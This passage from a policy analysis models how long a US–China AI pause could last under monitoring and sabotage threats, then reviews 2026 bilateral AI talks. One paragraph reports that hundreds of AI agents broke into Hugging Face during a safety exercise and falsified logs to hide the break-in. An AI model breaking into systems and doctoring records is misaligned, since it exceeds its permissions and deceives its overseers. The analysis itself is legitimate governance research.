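In the model, compute doubles every six months, whether or not there is a pause. Quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so research speed doubles every 12 months. The capability gap stays the same, but the later a follower starts cheating, the faster it crosses that gap.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
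|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so at month 24 both countries would rather race than accept the monitoring needed to prevent cheating. The agreement can hold only until month 18.9, when the window shrinks to its critical length. Hendrycks and his co-authors want their standoff to last some years, and Plan A's pause is supposed to last five.

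How long cooperation can last depends heavily on the price of monitoring. At half the price, cooperation can last until month 31.8. After that, a country that cheated could no longer catch up before the end of the pause, which Gan sets at 36 months, so the game no longer applies. At double the price, the countries would never agree to start.

The last safe date also comes earlier if governments respond slowly. If a country needs a month to restart its research after discovering a cheat, the date moves from month 18.9 to 14.8, and if it needs two months, to 10.9. An inspection standard can also become too weak even if inspectors keep meeting it. A system that detects cheating within ten months is fast enough on the first day of the pause, but a year later a cheat would overtake the leader before being detected.

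### When the rivals are nearly equal

The leader is only six months ahead but starts with a 12-month window, because the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it and has to close the last part of the gap through its own slower research.

A follower with as much compute as the leader doesn't have this problem. If it relied on its own research and were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the original price. At half the price, the critical window is only 3.45 months, so an agreement could at least begin.

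If the two countries are equally capable, one that cheats is ahead from the first day, and the other has time to respond only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a breakout succeeds once the cheating country has made as much progress as a full-speed programme would make in its first 12 months, cooperation can last until month 12.4. If six months' worth of progress is enough, no agreement is possible.

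Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China lags by about six months, which happens to match the lag in the model. But the same lag could mean a window of 12 months or of 4.4, depending on how much of China's progress comes from its own research. American chip controls would slow that research and lengthen the window, while leaks would shorten it. Gan finds that halving the rate at which ideas spread to the follower lengthens the initial window from 12 months to 14.9. If inspections under a transparency agreement spread the leader's methods faster, they would presumably shorten the window, reducing the time the agreement was supposed to provide.

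### How much weight the dates can bear

These dates are not forecasts. Gan calls the inputs illustrative and says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. Many of the other inputs come from the AI Futures Project's judgements about how fast AI might advance and how dangerous that would be.

How long cooperation can last depends heavily on how dangerous a race would be. The game's payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, which lets an agreement last 19 months. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, as Gan simulates it, the chance is 80%, and the risk under cooperation is correspondingly low. A leader that caught a rival cheating early in the pause would then rather keep waiting than restart such a deadly race, so its threat to restart would be empty and no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, the race becomes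 survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation is possible until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, avoiding it is worth so little that cooperation lasts only until month 0.1, or a few days.

How long the leader can wait also depends on what counts as losing. If the follower broke out at the start and the leader waited the full 36 months, the follower would overtake the leader's frozen systems, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. The game treats the follower's temporary lead as decisive. That makes sense if the follower could use the lead at once, perhaps to build a weapon. Otherwise, the leader has more time than the table implies.

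The model leaves out two problems, so it makes the agreement look easier than it would be. It has no false alarms, whereas a real monitoring system might produce hundreds a year. It also counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not what a state loses by showing a rival its data centres. If that loss added more than about three-quarters to the burden of monitoring, raising it from 27 per unit to more than 47, the state would refuse to join and the agreement would fail on the first day.

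Gan also examines each review date separately, without working out what governments would do if they foresaw the agreement's end. A government that expected the agreement to collapse in month 19 might decide to cheat in month 18, and its rival might anticipate that. But the prospect of renewing an agreement many times could give both sides more reason to keep to it.

### Adding sabotage to the model

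The only punishment in Gan's model is that the other country resumes the race. A threat of sabotage would be harsher, and the model's formulas are easy to extend to include one. The extension requires one new number, which is invented, like the model's other numbers.

Suppose a country that is caught cheating has its project sabotaged and ends up with 0.6 instead of 1.0. A cheat then loses 1.9 if caught, and the critical window becomes

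ln(2.6 ÷ 1.9) ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 5.6 months.

Cooperation can now last until about month 24, five months longer than before. The improvement is fairly small because the threat of a race already gave states most of their reason to cooperate. If sabotage followed only half of the discoveries, the agreement would last until about month 22.

Gan considers an agreement that also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, and extends the agreement to month 25.5. On these numbers, a shared safety programme gains slightly more time than a threat of sabotage, without risking war, and halving the cost of monitoring gains more than either.

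The extension also depends on the threat of sabotage being credible. After catching a cheat, a country can resume the race and expect a payoff of 1.0, so it will choose sabotage only if it expects more than that after allowing for retaliation. Otherwise, the cheat can expect nothing worse than a race, and the last safe date returns to month 18.9.

States could go further and threaten to sabotage any country that refuses to join. If refusal left both countries with 0.6, each would give up as much as 1.9 for cooperation, the critical window would fall to about 4.5 months, and the agreement could last until about month 30. But after month 24, monitoring would be so burdensome that both countries would be worse off than in an ordinary race without sabotage. They would stay in only because the threat had made leaving worse. Such an agreement might last longer in theory, but both governments would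 have good reason to seek a way out, for instance by making their projects harder to sabotage.

### Does information always calm a race?

The monitoring in this game reveals only whether a country is cheating. Real inspectors would also learn how far each project has progressed, and that knowledge could make a race more dangerous.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest model to show that the risk of disaster rises as competing AI teams learn more about each other. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. The result is surprising because one might expect secrecy to make the teams more reckless.

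Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, trace this result to the strong assumption that the team with the best performance is certain to win. In their own model of two states, luck also matters. Each state chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that it avoids disaster if it wins. Its performance is its research capability minus its spending on safety. A setting called decisiveness determines how much a small lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 99% chance when it is 50.

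Learning about a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. If the states find that they are far apart, they compete less, because the leader has room to be careful and the follower has little hope of winning. If they find that they are close, each cuts back on safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger on average unless decisiveness is high, meaning that a tiny lead almost settles the race. In that case, public knowledge of each state's capability is more dangerous than secrecy.

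The American atomic bomb project shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can drive a race even when the rivals are far apart. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But knowing that a rival is far behind may not reduce the risk if relations are bad. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Stafford and others in which a bigger gap lowers the risk between rivals that are not very hostile but raises it between those that are very hostile. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that, between moderately adversarial competitors, the one that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

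*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a winner-takes-all race in which a failed AI ruins everyone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that success is worth 100 to whoever deploys first, ruin costs each country 100, deployment costs 10, and the AI has a 30% chance of being safe. A country that deploys first can expect 30 − 70 − 10 = −50. If its rival deploys first, it can expect −70, so it deploys despite the heavy expected loss. Ruin would hurt it equally whoever deployed first, so making ruin worse doesn't make it more willing to wait. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region".

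Tan argues that reliable monitoring would help a great deal early in such a race, because a leader that could see its rival was years from deploying anything could wait until its own system was safe. Near the end, a lagging country might learn from the same monitoring that it was about to lose everything, and rush out an unsafe system. Tan proposes guaranteeing the loser half the benefits, so that neither country would gain by being first.

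This argument about monitoring is less solid than the rest of the paper because Tan makes it in words rather than equations. The equations also assume that someone is about to deploy. If each country would wait as long as the other did, waiting would reduce the danger, and the size of the potential disaster would matter again. Tan contrasts the model with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries choose whether to race at all and can settle into cooperation if the danger is great enough.

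Two models from 2026 also suggest that learning about a rival can have a different effect from learning about the technology. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026), more accurate information makes peace more likely, while higher stakes make it less likely. Even a small improvement in one side's information helps, though only about half as much as an improvement for both. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), confidence that superintelligence is possible encourages racing because it makes the leader self-assured and the follower desperate. Moderate doubt makes a pause rational in more cases, because neither side is sure there is anything to win. An inspection could therefore make peace more likely by proving a rival was harmless, but also encourage racing by showing that superintelligence was within reach.

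These results can be reconciled, because each depends on what a country learns. A country is mostly reassured to learn that its rival is far behind or keeping its promises, but it may be alarmed to learn that the rival is level with it or nearly finished, especially if a small lead would be decisive. This favours inspections that report whether a project complies over inspections that measure its progress, which is another reason, besides protecting secrets, to use a verdict-only inspector. It also favours starting early, while the finish still looks distant and the gap between the countries is less likely to be decisive.

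### The "Threat of Sabotage" regime

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for MIRI, describes four ways that governments might handle advanced AI. In one, Threat of Sabotage, states rely on threats without first agreeing to a pause. Countries keep their own AI development slow because they expect rivals to disrupt it otherwise. This scenario is close to MAIM, and Barnett and Scher think it might come about by default.

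They have "considerable uncertainty" about whether such a regime is likely, what it would look like and how stable it would be. They rate its risk of war as high, its risks of losing control of AI and of locking in a bad political order as middling, and its risk of misuse as low. They prefer an internationally agreed halt, which their institute campaigns for, so one would expect them to judge the alternatives harshly. But they acknowledge that the regime would slow AI development and need only limited cooperation.

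Its stability depends on a condition much like the one in Gan's model. States have to detect a dangerous project and respond to it within its breakout time, the time a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Barnett and Scher therefore look at how well states can see and sabotage each other's projects, and how long a breakout would take. They think visibility and the potential for sabotage are both probably high while the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but that this could change.

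States could deliberately improve all three. They could let each other monitor more, and they could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped ships under the Washington treaty of 1922. A milder step would be for both countries to freeze their stock of chips. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so a freeze would stop it from shrinking. But a freeze would preserve the leader's advantage in chips, which the follower might refuse to accept, and it would deny both countries the commercial benefits of more compute.

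Reducing the number of chips may not be enough once AI systems can do AI research. Barnett and Scher warn that breakout times could then be very short even with little compute, so states might have to delete their most capable systems and go back to weaker ones. They see no easy way to verify a deletion, and a single hidden copy would undo it.

They also point out that a stable standoff wouldn't make AI safe. Two countries that had convinced each other that they didn't want dominance might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. The threat of sabotage wouldn't reduce this risk unless states were also prepared to sabotage projects that were reckless but not hostile.

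### What would end an arrangement

A discovery could suddenly end a transparency arrangement. Research speed doubles every 12 months in Gan's model, so a new method that doubled the follower's research speed would shorten the response window as much as a year of normal progress would. If the discovery came after about month 7, the window would immediately fall below its critical length. This could happen without anyone breaking the rules, since researchers could work out the method on paper. The leader might not know that the window had become too short.

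Untracked chips have a more gradual effect. Quadrupling the follower's compute doubles its research speed, so hiding three times as many chips as it declared would also bring the end forward by a year. In Gan's example, the follower does so little research of its own that 1.7% of the leader's compute could match it. Hiding that much additional compute would bring the end forward by six months. A chip register that missed one or two chips in every hundred could therefore matter if the follower held most of the missing chips. Barnett and Scher add that new supply chains might produce unregistered chips.

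Dispersed training would make cheating harder to find, which would raise the cost of each unit of effective monitoring. A year into the pause, if that cost rose by about a quarter, both countries would prefer a race. Barnett and Scher raise the related possibility that a state could reach a dangerous capability by giving an existing model a small amount of extra training. Wherever the chips were, that training might finish before a rival had any warning.

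Stronger defences would remove the punishment rather than the warning. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage is possible, because usable methods might eventually run out. In the extended model, a country that became immune to sabotage would again risk only a race if it were caught, and the critical window would return to 6.89 months. If this happened in month 20, the threat of a race alone would have stopped being enough to hold the agreement together more than a month earlier.

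## What have the United States and China disclosed and threatened so far?

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in major military decisions. The agreements they announced included no inspections of AI projects, and neither government presented them as a way to avoid sabotage.

### The September agreement

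American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the second round of talks never took place after President Trump returned to office. In Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue.

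Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the new talks, which began in New York in September. According to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade negotiations. Trade officials could probably set up a hotline, but they would need a lot of technical and intelligence help to negotiate access to a data centre.

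Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and made the dialogue official. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical announcements. Both governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again no later than November, and set up a channel for incidents. The Americans called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the Chinese called them the AI Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the American name doesn't mean the talks are about AI vastly better than humans. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept its own.

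The White House gave no opening date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House also didn't specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent getting into computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

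A channel like this could matter a good deal if states are also ready to sabotage each other, because an AI agent that escapes control can do the same things as a saboteur. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide the break-in. If they had broken into a Chinese AI company instead, China's government might well have taken it for an American attack. A quick call could prevent retaliation. But a government that had attacked on purpose could also call and claim an accident, so the caller would need to offer evidence, probably including a company's internal records.

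A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), retells a CNN report about a different kind of accident. In the spring of 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly identified it as carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the assessment and stopped the operation. The commentary suggests that this near miss led to the channel, because the New York talks began two days after CNN published the story. The timing is weak evidence, since the talks were held to prepare for a summit anyway and neither government has linked the two events.

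According to the commentary, the main unsettled question is who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. China wants reciprocal rules so that the United States can't set the threshold alone. The same disagreement would arise over a redline for sabotage, with much more at stake.

### What came out of the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover the alert channel and methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing a test method gives away fairly little, because it shows a rival how a developer looks for dangerous abilities but not what the developer found.

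Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the next day they had agreed no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a broader and vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

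VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned the military understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would be very hard to monitor from outside, because an attack ordered by a commander may look exactly like one ordered by software.

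Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The leaders met within the November deadline, but officials had been preparing a separate, formal session. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* dates that session to 27 November. It is unclear whether the session took place and, if so, what it produced.

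### Has either government threatened sabotage?

The September announcements and the reported remarks about AI by Bessent, Trump and Xi around the Shenzhen summit contain no threat to sabotage AI projects. They also don't describe a rival's pursuit of superintelligence as grounds for an attack. MAIM remains a proposal from outside government.

Official silence is weak evidence that a government has no secret plans for sabotage, because a government with such plans would want to hide them. It is better evidence that deterrence is not in place, because deterrence works only if the other side knows about the threat.

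Both states have shown that they are making general preparations for cyber operations against each other. In its 2018 cyber strategy, the US Defense Department committed to disrupting malicious cyber activity at its source. In February 2024, American agencies said that hackers backed by the Chinese state had broken into the networks of American energy, water and transport systems so that they could disrupt those systems in a crisis. China has publicly denied such accusations, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had privately and indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan.

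If that report is right, China has already used the fear of cyberattack to send a political message about Taiwan, not AI. Access to a power grid could also be used against a data centre. So the means for some of the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe may exist, but these official statements don't contain the redline that would turn those means into a threat against AI projects.

The pressure both governments apply openly is economic. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.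 China also has strong leverage because it controls roughly 70% of the world's supply of rare earth minerals, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student's prize essay.

Chip controls, like sabotage, can delay a rival's AI project, but with much less risk of war. In principle, the United States could offer to relax them in return for inspections. But 虎嗅网's commentary notes that the American trade representative had ruled out discussing chip controls at the September talks. Trump also said after Shenzhen that he would sell China only older chips. If the controls stay in place whatever China discloses, it has little to gain by disclosing more, just as Iraq thought it had little to gain under sanctions.

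### The companies that would have to open up

A government can promise access to an AI project only if it can get the company running it to cooperate. The China Focus essay counts perhaps two dozen organisations at the frontier across the two countries, few enough for officials to summon every chief executive. It names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in China.

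The essay also describes each company as closely tied to the state, which is too simple, at least for the American companies. It reports that the Pentagon banned Anthropic's model Claude after the company insisted on conditions for military use. A company that refuses its own government's terms is unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors just because that government asks it to.

Chinese companies have less room to refuse. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, and the government has many informal ways to pressure a business. But the government can give a company orders without knowing what it does. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a private hedge fund. Chinese officials might be able to order an inspection more easily than American officials, but they could still be surprised by the results.

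There is a precedent for inspecting private companies in both countries: international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. A 1998 American law lets the government get a warrant if an owner refuses, but it also lets the president turn down an inspection that may threaten national security. A president could easily make that claim about a leading AI laboratory. Chemical inspectors are also easier to accept than a rival's officials because they work for an international body.

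### Openness to whom?

Much AI transparency is meant for audiences other than rival states. A company can open its projects to its own government, outside evaluators or the public, and each kind of disclosure gives a rival different information.

Even the US government has no general right to know about AI companies' safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. No federal law explicitly requires companies to report them, according to 李 and 赫德林 in *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*. Some states have reporting laws, but the federal bills have stalled. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments by leading companies, requires no report to a regulator and sets no deadlines. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on a way for companies to report incidents, but it isn't a regulator and can't enforce its recommendations.

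Since 2023, China has required public generative AI services to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms, though these rules are largely about content. 李 and 赫德林 argue that leading companies in both countries still don't supply the information the incident channel would need. Triolo thinks both governments must first require companies to report incidents at home. Otherwise a government could share everything it knew and still omit a major incident because the company involved hadn't reported it.

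Outside evaluators can learn more than the public and publish a conclusion without publishing the evidence. Their conclusion may satisfy an American official who trusts them, but a Chinese official would have no particular reason to believe an American nonprofit given access by an American company.

AI companies in both countries already make quite a lot public. According to the China Focus essay, the three leading American companies publish some of their tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the leading Chinese companies have signed a voluntary pledge with similar promises. Many Chinese developers also release their models' weights, so American laboratories can test those models without permission.

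Public comparisons show roughly how close the two countries' released models are. On one leaderboard, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, according to figures 虎嗅网 takes from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. That gap means users would prefer the American model's answer about 55% of the time. The figures date from around March 2026 and cover only models that people outside the companies could use.

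A released model's weights don't show which experiments its developer is running now, how much of the research is done by AI systems, or what the next model can do. A government worried about an intelligence recursion would most want to know these things. China's open models therefore make its abilities easier to measure but don't reveal much about its current projects. American companies that keep their best weights secret reveal even less.

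Public disclosure may also alarm a rival. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers, according to Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). (Dodge and Hochberg note that Claude, another Anthropic model, wrote most of the part of the article containing this account.) Anthropic gave defenders access so they could fix the flaws, but a foreign government could just as easily read the announcement as proof that an American company had found thousands of ways into its computers.

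### American objections

Dodge and Hochberg make a blunt American case against agreements. They expect China to cheat while American companies obey, because American courts enforce treaties and the Chinese Communist Party is above the law. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms control agreements. They also think China wants limits mainly because it is behind and would gain if everyone slowed down.

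The legal systems do differ, which is a good reason not to rely on Chinese declarations alone. The difference is a weaker argument against inspections, which are meant for states that don't trust each other. Dodge and Hochberg answer that verification is "almost impossible", because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any visible change in the equipment. That is a strong objection to counting chips, but a weaker one to Cankaya's still unproven plan to check records of what the chips do.

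They conclude that the United States should deny China the technology and develop it as fast as possible. They don't discuss whether China might turn to sabotage if it expected this strategy to succeed.

American officials also worry about copying. Fudan University describes a White House memorandum accusing foreign actors, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training new models on their answers. A company that believes its rivals already copy its models this way will not want to show those rivals its training methods as well.

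The Trump administration is reluctant to slow down AI development. VOA quotes Trump as opposing any "globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to keep their lead. In May he told interviewers that the United States could discuss AI with China precisely because it was ahead. An agreement made on that basis could be harder to keep if China caught up, which is when each side would most want to know what the other was doing.

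Trump also said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. That would rule out the American half of Plan A's exchange of vulnerable sites, as well as Patell and Guest's suggestion that the leading state place its chips in a country it doesn't control.

### Chinese objections

The Chinese objections in Fudan University's analysis are to American policy, not to MAIM, and they don't show whether Chinese strategists accept MAIM's logic. But several of them are relevant to whether China would open its projects.

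American rules from January 2026 require certain chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing. Fudan University reports that this increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and doubts that China will build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it considers insecure. The chips that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, which report their own location, would raise the same fear.

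China is also becoming less dependent on such chips. Chinese products made up more than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University. American sales records will therefore cover less and less of China's compute, and the United States will need Chinese cooperation to count the rest.

Bessent claims that Chinese chipmaking is probably "many years behind". China would be reluctant to let an inspection confirm this, especially while the United States is tightening its chip controls.

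Fudan University also contrasts two purposes for the talks. Bessent has emphasised keeping advanced models away from criminals and terrorists. Both governments want this, and neither would have to reveal much about its own research to do it. He has also said the United States would put American values into its AI practices and then "roll those out to the world". China has an obvious reason to accept the first aim and resist the second, and an inspection standard written in Washington would look like part of the second.

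Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can currently support. He argues that China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation, but he still sees the talks as a useful way to build confidence. Triolo thinks the incident channel could survive a period of tension if the two sides agree on how to protect the sensitive information that passes through it.
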